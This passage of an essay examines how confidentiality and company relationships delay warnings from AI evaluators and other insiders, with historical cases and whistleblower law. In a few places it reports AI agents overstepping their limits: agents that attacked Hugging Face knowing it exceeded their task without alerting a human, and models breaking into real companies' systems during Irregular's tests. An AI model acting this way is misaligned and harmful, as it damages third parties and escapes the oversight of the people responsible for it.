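METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR says in both of its 2026 reports that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR was under pressure partly because it feared deterring developers from inviting any outside researchers. An evaluator who never wanted to work with OpenAI again could still feel this pressure, because developers might respond to her bluntness by shutting out other evaluators.

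According to the Frontier Risk Report, METR contested redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

METR lists these cuts among the effects of its need for good relations, although any careful writer would cut a claim that was both weak and irrelevant. This suggests that METR might have kept a flattering claim with the same faults. The missing comparisons probably matter more. A researcher choosing an employer or a legislator deciding whom to question would have wanted them, and their absence most helped whichever company had the weakest safeguards.

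Small concessions of this kind can each be reasonable. Suppose an evaluator expects invitations to four more investigations, each with a 30% chance of uncovering something important. If arguing over one sentence would lower her chance of each invitation from 100% to 90%, she would lose 4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12 important findings on average, so she should give up any sentence worth less than that. If evaluators reason this way about every awkward sentence, their published reports will be consistently milder than their private ones, even though nobody has suppressed anything very important.

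Some critics concluded that the Hugging Face report was not independent at all. One argued that OpenAI could cut the text and later withdraw METR's access, and that the company received public credit for an independent investigation without undergoing one. This critic praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI's terms. A reader of the summary of METR's Frontier Risk Report similarly argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

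METR says in both reports that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. It found OpenAI very forthcoming and called the Hugging Face investigation an excellent precedent. Other readers agreed that the investigation, despite its limits, was much better than having only the company's account.

METR vouches for what it wrote, and there is some reason to believe it. It reported that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task and carried on anyway, and that the investigators found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. A company with complete control over the text would probably have wanted a gentler version. But METR's critics are mainly concerned with what it couldn't investigate or chose not to say, and its confidence in its conclusions doesn't answer that concern. A reader can therefore give a damaging finding in such a report nearly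 full weight, but has little reason to be reassured when the report doesn't criticise, say, a company's safeguards.

The next investigation may also be harder. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and described them as forthcoming. OpenAI has since dismissed Korbak, its technical contact for METR, and he says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Public accident investigators don't have to worry about being invited back, because an airline can't refuse them.

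### When the facts are already public

Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators say about public information, as in the policy METR described in February 2026. METR wrote these rules to protect the secrets that companies and governments share with it, and no company imposes them.

The policy lets staff comment only when public information thoroughly supports what they say, and they must make clear that they are relying on that information. They may still make specific comparisons, such as saying that METR found one company's model better than another's at working autonomously. But they may not make blanket statements about what no company can yet do, even if all the public evidence supports them.

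Suppose Ines has tested an unreleased model that can do something no public model can, and a journalist asks her whether any AI can do it yet. She would be lying if she said no and breaking her confidentiality agreement if she said yes. If she refuses to answer, but answered similar questions last month, the journalist can guess why. To avoid giving anything away, she has to refuse such questions even when she has no secret to keep.

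A rule that protects secrets this well must also stop many harmless remarks. Even a remark with a public source can reveal confidential information. If Ines learned in confidence that a company's safeguards were weak, she might start citing published doubts about them more often. Each citation would be proper, but a listener who knew she had tested the company's model might notice the change, so to be completely safe she would have to avoid the subject.

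METR tries to prevent even indirect leaks. Its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers METR's funding and relationships with companies as well as the companies' models. METR warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets if they may have inside knowledge of the topic, and about putting sensitive information in calendar event names, which appear on displays outside meeting rooms. New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. METR also logs slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

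These are good habits for an organisation that companies trust with unreleased models, and the policy leaves room for specific criticism. But an evaluator who has worked with a company needs thorough public evidence to call it reckless, whereas a blogger can do so from a press release and a hunch. The evaluator also has colleagues who will notice if she gets it wrong. Barnes thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements were the main reason researchers kept criticism to themselves. Part of the agreements' effect may come from this extra caution about subjects they don't cover.

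### The intrusions during Irregular's tests

The security firm Irregular tests models for several frontier AI companies. In May 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Google's Gemini. The tests should have had no internet connection but did, and Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the companies concerned in late July.

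The companies told the public at different times. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after reviewing its own records and finding three intrusions. OpenAI and Meta made separate disclosures. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

The staggered announcements delayed the news and also made one supplier's problem look like a string of separate breakouts by different companies' models, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Four independent cases would suggest a widespread problem with the models, but they are much weaker evidence of one if they all happened because a single supplier set up its tests badly. Irregular was in the best position to explain this in July, since it knew about all four cases.

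Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, said that all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. It said Irregular had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. Google had not yet said anything publicly, so a reader could easily have concluded that no fourth company was involved. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, had asked on 7 August whether more companies were involved.

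Irregular also had its own reputation to protect, and not everyone accepted its explanation. Woodward, an outside expert, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" and accused the firm of wordplay. The objection is fair, because the models did different things once they were online. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model attacked a real company that happened to share its name with a fictional target, and in another, a model scanned thousands of targets before it broke into one. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

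It is unknown whether a confidentiality agreement delayed the disclosure of the Gemini intrusions. Neither The Business Times nor ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions one. Testing firms often have contracts that forbid them to name their customers, and Irregular may have had one with Google, or it may have kept quiet to avoid upsetting a customer. Its phrase about respecting customers' processes fits either explanation.

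Such an agreement would normally bind the tester, so it would not explain why Google itself said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google did not think the intrusions required public disclosure. Google said its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases. It also said that it had notified the authorities and made sure the three affected companies knew. Those were the most urgent warnings, but outsiders had no way to check whether Gemini had really stopped by itself, and they didn't know about the intrusions until September.

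## Delayed warnings in medicine, tobacco and intelligence oversight

The public learned of the Gemini intrusions about four months after they happened. In medicine, tobacco and intelligence oversight, some warnings took years to come out, and enough documents are now public to show what delayed them.

### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with three competing versions. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its makers claimed that other versions were not equivalent. Dong had recently published a letter that favoured Synthroid, and both she and Flint expected the study to favour it too. Under the contract she signed in May 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint.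 According to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, she assumed the clause was routine. The university's rules forbade such clauses, but nobody there had checked the contract.

Dong finished the study in December 1990. Patients with underactive thyroids had taken each of the four versions for at least six weeks, in random order, and the researchers had not known who was taking which. In *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (1997), Dong, Hauck and colleagues reported relative bioequivalence between 0.95 and 1.07, where 1 is a perfect match, well within the standard of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They concluded that most patients could take any of the four, and estimated that switching from Synthroid might save $356 million a year.

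Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It objected to how Dong had chosen patients, checked that they took their pills, measured their hormones and analysed the results. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and Boots had agreed to the statistical methods it criticised. Its employees later reanalysed the data with a correction for patients' baseline hormone levels and concluded that the versions were not interchangeable after all. Dong's team thought the correction was inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels.

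Boots did have a reasonable point about individual patients. Average levels of thyrotropin, an important long-term measure of treatment, were similar across the four versions, but individual levels differed. Rennie accepted that this might matter to someone switching versions. In *The ATA Unveils New Data to FDA On Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine*, the American Thyroid Association later advised patients to stay on one brand until better tests had proved the products equivalent. Its view deserves some caution, because it had received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Synthroid's makers in the 1990s. But other scientists could hardly debate whether the differences mattered while they weren't allowed to read the study.

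JAMA accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but she withdrew it twelve days before that date. The university's lawyers had earlier told her that such clauses had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer said the university would not defend her if Boots sued. Boots was about to sell its drug business, so the damages could have been very large. The clause left the company free to use her data, and its employees published their reanalysis that year, without crediting her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor.

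The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996, and the campaign group Public Citizen raised it with the FDA. In November the FDA found that the company had misbranded Synthroid and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Less than three weeks later, the company agreed not to block the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after Dong finished the study. Her team estimated that the 27 months between the planned and actual publication could have cost patients and insurers nearly $800 million, assuming everyone would have switched at once.

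The university already had the right rule when Dong signed the contract, but it had no way to enforce it and did not generally require central review of such contracts until 1993.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, treated patients with thalassaemia, an inherited disease. The regular transfusions they needed overloaded their bodies with iron, and the standard drug for removing it was so burdensome that some patients stopped taking it. Olivieri hoped to replace it with deferiprone, an oral drug, and the drug company Apotex agreed to sponsor her trials. In April 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract that kept their findings secret during a new trial and for a year afterwards. They also needed Apotex's approval to publish. University of Toronto policy allowed these terms.

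*The Olivieri Report*, the product of a 2001 inquiry, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which commissioned it, had already intervened in support of Olivieri, but the report quotes Apotex's letters at length.

By August 1995, ten of the 21 patients Olivieri could assess in an older, long-running trial showed signs that deferiprone was losing its effect. In early 1996 she concluded that this put patients at risk, because excess iron damages major organs. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform patients. A year later she found that the drug might also worsen liver scarring.

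Apotex thought she had misread the data. Doctors running trials elsewhere did not think her findings serious enough to report to their own ethics boards, but they had no patients who had taken the drug for long. In July 1996 a panel of four experts also sided with Apotex, which had chosen and paid them. One member later said the company had not given the panel up-to-date data, and another soon reported a similar loss of effect in her own patients.

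Despite these concerns, American regulators approved deferiprone in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. The inquiry thought patients were entitled to hear about the risk whichever side was right, because they could not give informed consent to a trial without knowing what worried the doctor running it.

On 24 May 1996 Apotex ended both trials and threatened to "pursue all legal remedies" if Olivieri disclosed her findings. For the next year it sent her or her lawyers about one warning a month. She still disclosed her findings to her patients by late July, to Canada's drug regulator in August and at a conference in December. But Apotex's warnings led her to withdraw two conference papers on the liver risk in early 1997, though she then resubmitted one. After she presented it in April, at least one group of doctors, in Switzerland, checked its own patients for liver damage.

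Apotex's warnings to Olivieri covered results that its confidentiality clause did not. She had found the first risk in a trial with a separate contract, which had no such clause. Her lawyers never made this argument, and the inquiry could not find out why. Spurgeon, in *Report clears researcher who broke drug company agreement*, wrote that she had broken a confidentiality agreement, but that was true of only some of the results she disclosed.

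Like Dong, Olivieri got little help from her university, which was discussing a donation of many millions of dollars with Apotex. But a doctors' mutual defence organisation agreed to support her if Apotex sued, after two eminent doctors had explained to its lawyer why she needed to publish. Dong had no such support, which probably explains much of the difference between her delay and Olivieri's, which was a matter of months. Legal support was not enough for Koren, whose research Apotex was still funding. He had lawyers from the same organisation, yet he took his name off the conference papers and said he was not in a position to confront Apotex in a lawsuit.

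In March 2001 the University of Toronto announced that it and its teaching hospitals would ban contract terms that could keep researchers from disclosing risks. The dean of medicine said such a policy would probably have prevented the whole conflict. Olivieri accepted a new restriction in 2004, when she and Apotex settled their defamation claims. According to CAUT (2009), the settlement barred her from disparaging the company or deferiprone and required Apotex to pay her $800,000.

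### The journal editors' rule

A university that bans gag clauses risks losing sponsors to one that doesn't. The Toronto inquiry had seen recent contracts signed elsewhere in Canada and in the United States that were more restrictive than Olivieri's.

Editors from several medical journals discussed Dong's case at a meeting in Nottingham in June 1996. In September 2001 their group, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, published a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not review or publish research if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They would also ask authors to describe the sponsor's role, and some journals would require an author to sign a statement that she had full access to the data and took responsibility for the analysis.

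The rule's main strength is that a company that wants a favourable result in a leading journal has to give up its veto before it knows the result. But the rule does little to restrain a company that doesn't need a journal article, and editors usually have to rely on what authors tell them about their contracts. AI evaluators have no comparable institution to set this condition for them, so they have to negotiate publication rights one contract at a time.

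Evidence of its effect is mixed. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed 107 American medical schools for a 2005 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor decide whether results should be published, although half would let the sponsor draft the article. The survey does not show that the editors caused this, since some universities, including Dong's, had banned sponsor vetoes long before. In Denmark, Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) compared plans for company-initiated trials from the mid-1990s and 2004, and found that sponsors had kept much the same control over publication.

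### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco company

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, America's third-largest tobacco company, from 1989 until it fired him in March 1993. Several months later the company sued him for discussing his severance package and cut off the pay and health insurance it had promised him. One of his daughters needed expensive daily care. According to 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), the company restored the insurance only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement, which PBS dates to November 1993.

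Wigand said that Brown & Williamson's executives privately called cigarettes a way of delivering nicotine. The company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Wigand also said that a company lawyer had cut the discussion of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a research meeting, and that Sandefur had kept the flavouring coumarin in pipe tobacco after Wigand warned him it could cause cancer. The company denied his account of these conversations, called him a liar and said it had used coumarin safely. Internal documents that a paralegal had taken from the company's law firm supported much of what Wigand said about nicotine.

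The agreement didn't silence Wigand completely. In spring 1994 he notified the company and then spoke to investigators from Congress and the FDA. Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* credits him with helping the FDA obtain thousands of pages of evidence by the end of that summer, but the public still hadn't heard from him.

In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for the CBS news programme 60 Minutes. In November CBS's top lawyer stopped the story. CBS had not signed Wigand's confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson, but she feared that the tobacco company would sue CBS for "tortious interference", which here meant persuading Wigand to break the agreement.

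CBS had some reason to worry. Shepard (1996) reported in *Fighting Back* that it had paid Wigand $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier story and promised to protect him financially if someone sued him for libel. A court might have treated these as inducements. But a lawyer for a media defence group told Shepard that companies that had made such a claim over a published story had never won. CBS was also about to merge with another company, and the lawyer who stopped the story stood to gain nearly $1.2 million. The network said the merger had played no part in the decision. The lawyers did not cause the whole delay, because the producer had still wanted another month or two to check Wigand's claims.

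Somebody leaked a draft transcript to the New York Daily News, which published Wigand's main allegations on 17 November. Brown & Williamson sued him four days later, and a Kentucky judge temporarily barred him from talking about research into tobacco's harms. By the end of the month, he had testified under oath in Mississippi, which was suing tobacco companies over the cost of smoking-related illness. The judge there sealed the testimony, as The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reported. The testimony also leaked, and The Wall Street Journal published it in January 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*.

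CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February, nearly three years after Wigand lost his job. The network said Brown & Williamson might still sue, but CBS no longer had much to gain by holding back claims that anyone could read in a newspaper.

By June 1997 Wigand was teaching school science for about a tenth of his old salary. The company dropped its lawsuit against him that month as a condition of a proposed settlement between tobacco companies and state governments, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand*. That deal failed in Congress, but a 1998 settlement made the companies open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. It did not stop companies from asking their researchers for the same kind of lifelong promise of confidentiality.

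### Senator Rockefeller's sealed letter

Members of Congress who receive secret briefings can be even less free to discuss what they learn than Dong or Olivieri, who could at least consult lawyers and colleagues. On 17 July 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed four members on a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that was intercepting some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without warrants. One of the four was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The secrecy rules kept him from discussing the programme with his staff or most of the committee.

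Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that without independent advice he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

The secrecy kept him from warning anyone and from finding out whether he had anything to warn about. He had good reason to want a lawyer's opinion, because in March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme as legal. President Bush changed it after several of them prepared to resign.

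The New York Times revealed the programme on 16 December 2005, 29 months after Rockefeller wrote his letter. The newspaper had held the story for about a year after the government argued that publication would damage national security. Bush defended the programme partly by saying that officials had briefed congressional leaders about it more than a dozen times. Rockefeller then released his letter to show that he had never approved the programme.

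Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive, and that "feigning helplessness" was not one of them. Rockefeller could probably have pressed harder in private. But most of a senator's power depends on other senators' votes, and Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues what they would be voting on.

A 2008 law gave a court a limited role in supervising this kind of surveillance. Since 2010, a president who tells only a few leaders about a covert action has had to explain why in writing and give the rest of the intelligence committees a general description of the action. Because that rule applies to covert action, it might not have helped Rockefeller, whose briefing was about surveillance.

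### Senator Wyden's hints

Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the same committee, knew more but could say little in public. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that the phone records of millions of people who weren't suspected of anything were relevant, because investigators might later need to search those records for connections.

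On 26 May 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend parts of the Patriot Act, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Senate extended it for four years, by 72 votes to 23. Listeners could tell from his warning that the government was hiding something, but not that it was collecting their phone records. The government's defenders later pointed out that judges had repeatedly approved the collection and that senators could read a classified explanation before they voted. That is a fair answer to a senator who didn't read the explanation, but the public wasn't allowed to see it.

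At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but did not contradict him publicly. Three months later, two years after Wyden's speech, The Guardian published a court order that revealed the collection. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Congress then passed a law that ended it and required the government to review the secret court's important rulings for publication.

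### Why senators seldom use their immunity

Wyden could have revealed the programme on the Senate floor without fear of prosecution. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in June 1971, when he read aloud at a subcommittee meeting from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that Ellsberg had copied. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what happened at the meeting, but not for their arrangements with a private publisher to print the papers.

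The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from prosecutors and courts, but not from each other. Either house can censure or expel one of its members, and the Senate can remove a senator from the intelligence committee for revealing secrets. If that had happened to Wyden, he would have lost his access to secrets and his chance to question people like Clapper. The officials Thomson described held back over Vietnam for a similar reason, though no such rule applied to them.

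The Senate also has an official route for releasing classified information. The intelligence committee can vote to release it, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. A lone critic needs a majority at each step, and the Senate is not known to have overruled a president this way. Some members also doubt that one senator should decide alone what the country's enemies may learn, which is reasonable because a senator can misjudge a danger just as an employee can.

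### What released each warning

The table measures each delay from a different starting point, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Insider | Delay | What released the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Dong | Over six years from the end of her study | A newspaper investigation and pressure from the FDA |
| Olivieri | A few months before her patients knew, and most of a year before she presented her results at a conference | Her own decision, with a promise of legal support |
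| Wigand | Nearly three years from his dismissal | Leaks of his interview and testimony |
| Rockefeller | 29 months from his letter | A newspaper report based on other people's disclosures |
| Wyden | Two years from his speech | Snowden's leak |

Olivieri was the only one who made her findings public mainly by her own decision. Wigand also decided to talk, but most people heard his claims only because others leaked them. Neither Rockefeller nor Wyden revealed the secrets himself. When a system relies on leaks, a second insider has to take the risk that the first would not or could not take.

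Official channels achieved some results. Wigand helped the FDA, and Olivieri's ethics board backed her decision to inform patients. But Cheney did not want to act on the private warning he received, and such warnings worked only when the recipient was both able and willing to act.

These cases make silence look shorter than it usually is, because researchers can study only the warnings that came out. If each suppressed warning had a 10% chance of coming out in any given year, 65% would be out after ten years, with an average delay of about four and a half years. A historian who knew nothing of the other 35% would think suppression was fairly brief, though the true average is ten years.

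The known cases may be unusual in other ways too. Dong had a prestigious university and a leading journal on her side for much of the dispute, and Wigand had been a senior executive whose claims matched leaked documents. A junior researcher with one worrying result might have given up without anyone noticing. Journalists would also have less of a story if a company stopped an insider from publishing a mistaken warning about a good drug, so famous cases probably make insiders look more reliable than they are.

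Surveys can reach some of the people whose cases never became public. Rennie cites a survey of about 2,100 American life scientists, published in the same issue of JAMA as Dong's study. Of the 410 who said they had delayed publication by more than six months, 28% (about 115) gave slowing the spread of "undesired results" as a reason. The survey did not establish whether the researchers or their sponsors had wanted the delay, and it would have missed anyone whose contract made them afraid to answer.

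## Where the law lets an insider take a warning

Olivieri could defy Apotex because a doctors' organisation had promised to support her if the company sued. Whistleblower laws protect some insiders who have no such promise, but the protection depends heavily on whom they tell. A researcher may be safe if she reports a fault to a regulator but lose her job if she tells a journalist the same thing. For each possible recipient, she has to know whether the law covers people like her and the information she has, and whether a contract can take the protection away.

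### Inside the company

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Under it, officers, employees and "extended workers" could take concerns to a manager, the personnel department, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI banned retaliation against anyone who reported in good faith, even if the concern later proved unfounded, and prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous callers.

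This first policy treated an AI safety problem as misconduct only if someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI classed objections to a launch or a research plan as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the teams in charge of the subject. A researcher's complaint that a launch was reckless could therefore go to the people who had planned it. Transformer saw a further conflict of interest, because the reporting channels ran through the same legal team that would have to respond on the company's behalf.

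OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced the company's earlier policy in January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns. The category covers weak safeguards, gaps in testing and risks from new capabilities, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The compliance team now runs the hotline, reviews these concerns with experts, and can pass them to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

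In this review, though, the compliance team checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. If executives already know about a danger and have decided to launch anyway, the review can end there. The two employees who reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly had already reached the decision makers. The hotline would have helped them only if the compliance team had taken the matter to the board.

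The same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of unauthorised communication channels as examples of misconduct. Later that year OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, partly, it said, because staff had no approval to use Signal. An employee who calls the hotline is acting within this policy, but one who first asks an outside expert whether her worry is sound may be breaking it.

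It is also unclear how far employees could hold OpenAI to its promises. AIWI warned that the protection against retaliation might be voluntary and not legally binding. It found no clear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is narrower. Transformer reported in December 2025 that the company was about to release it. The document that AIWI reviewed covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing severe risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not yet made public. Staff therefore cannot use this channel to report a danger that the scaling policy permits, and Anthropic can change what they may report through it by rewriting the scaling policy.

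Publishing a policy doesn't show whether it works. AIWI founder Karl Koch told Transformer that he wanted companies to publish figures on how often staff use these channels and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not agreed to this. Another company, which Koch didn't name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for openness.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to provide an internal channel through which certain employees can report catastrophic risks anonymously. The company must give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This goes further than OpenAI's policy because the board learns of a concern even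 if the compliance team thinks it unimportant.

### To an American regulator

The American rule with the longest record against gag clauses is Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers contractors as well as employees.

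The SEC first enforced its rule against impeding reports to the agency in April 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement that the company might dismiss them if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the statement had stopped anyone from contacting it, but KBR still paid a $130,000 penalty because the wording could have discouraged people. KBR also rewrote the statement to tell employees that they could go to government agencies without asking first.

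In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to look at OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cited The Washington Post, they alleged that the company's agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that workers had to waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation. It didn't matter that OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, because the SEC had penalised a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, over such a waiver in 2023.

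OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and a sixth, Chuck Grassley, asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. AIWI notes that nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted.

The SEC's programme also pays whistleblowers, with more than $2.2 billion awarded to over 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025) in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. An award could make up for some lost equity. But a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation, so the researcher would need evidence of one, such as the company telling investors that its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't.

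An employee may also fear that the company will accuse her of stealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts, including those with individual contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue over other disclosures, but it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from a worker it didn't notify. The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, so a company can still argue that she broke her contract. It also doesn't protect someone who suspects a danger but no violation of law.

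California's SB 53 was partly an attempt to fill that gap. It bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. It also bars them from retaliating against her for doing so. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company is putting the public in specific and substantial danger from what the law calls a "catastrophic risk", or that it has broken the state's new transparency rules for AI developers.

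Both of the main definitions are narrow. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

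- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude many risks. If a chatbot encouraged two hundred distressed people, one at a time, to harm themselves, the number of casualties could be well over 50 and the risk still wouldn't count.

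Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above this threshold. This is slightly too harsh, because the law's protection for reporting violations has no such threshold. The new transparency rules forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can fine a large developer for departing from its own published safety framework. A covered employee who sees her company break a promise in that framework can therefore report it without estimating how many people could die. An older California statute protects ordinary employees who report violations of law, so it would probably protect colleagues outside the safety teams who reported the broken promise.

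The law helps an employee prove retaliation. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to step in before trial must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

In a case like Korbak's, these rules would protect some warnings at most. His warnings to managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents might qualify, if he had reason to believe the danger was catastrophic. Conversations with METR would not, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients. The law also would not cover every safety dispute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product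 launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns about children's safety would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe.

A report to the Attorney General may go no further. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the governor, legislators or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly summary of anonymous, aggregated information. If seven employees reported dangers in a year, the summary might give the number of reports without identifying the companies or models involved.

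### To a European regulator

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers many more kinds of people, including employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers, provided they learned of the problem through their work. It also protects legal entities connected with the person reporting, such as the testing firm that employs her. People can report breaches of EU law in listed fields either inside the organisation or to an authority, and they don't have to go to their employer first.

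Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover reports of breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. For roughly the first eight months, people who reported a breach of the AI Act had no guarantee that the directive would protect them, unless the breach also fell under a field the directive already covered, such as product safety.

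No agreement or condition of employment can remove the directive's protection. A reporter is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she was reporting. Reporters who meet the conditions can also reveal trade secrets lawfully. If a reporter shows that she made a report and suffered harm, an EU court must presume that the punishment was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

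British law protects a worker's disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. The danger need not involve a breach of the law. She can tell her employer or a lawyer fairly freely. She can also tell a regulator on an official list, if the matter falls within its field and she reasonably believes that what she reports is substantially true. Britain has no single AI regulator, so a researcher with a worrying test result may struggle to decide which listed regulator to tell.

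Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 limits Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. It voids any term in a worker's agreement with her employer to the extent that the term would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, which is a real risk for civil servants who test models under official-secrets law.

### To the public

Neither SB 53 nor the other American rules above protect an employee of an AI company who tells a newspaper about a danger. Europe protects some public warnings, but only as a second or third choice.

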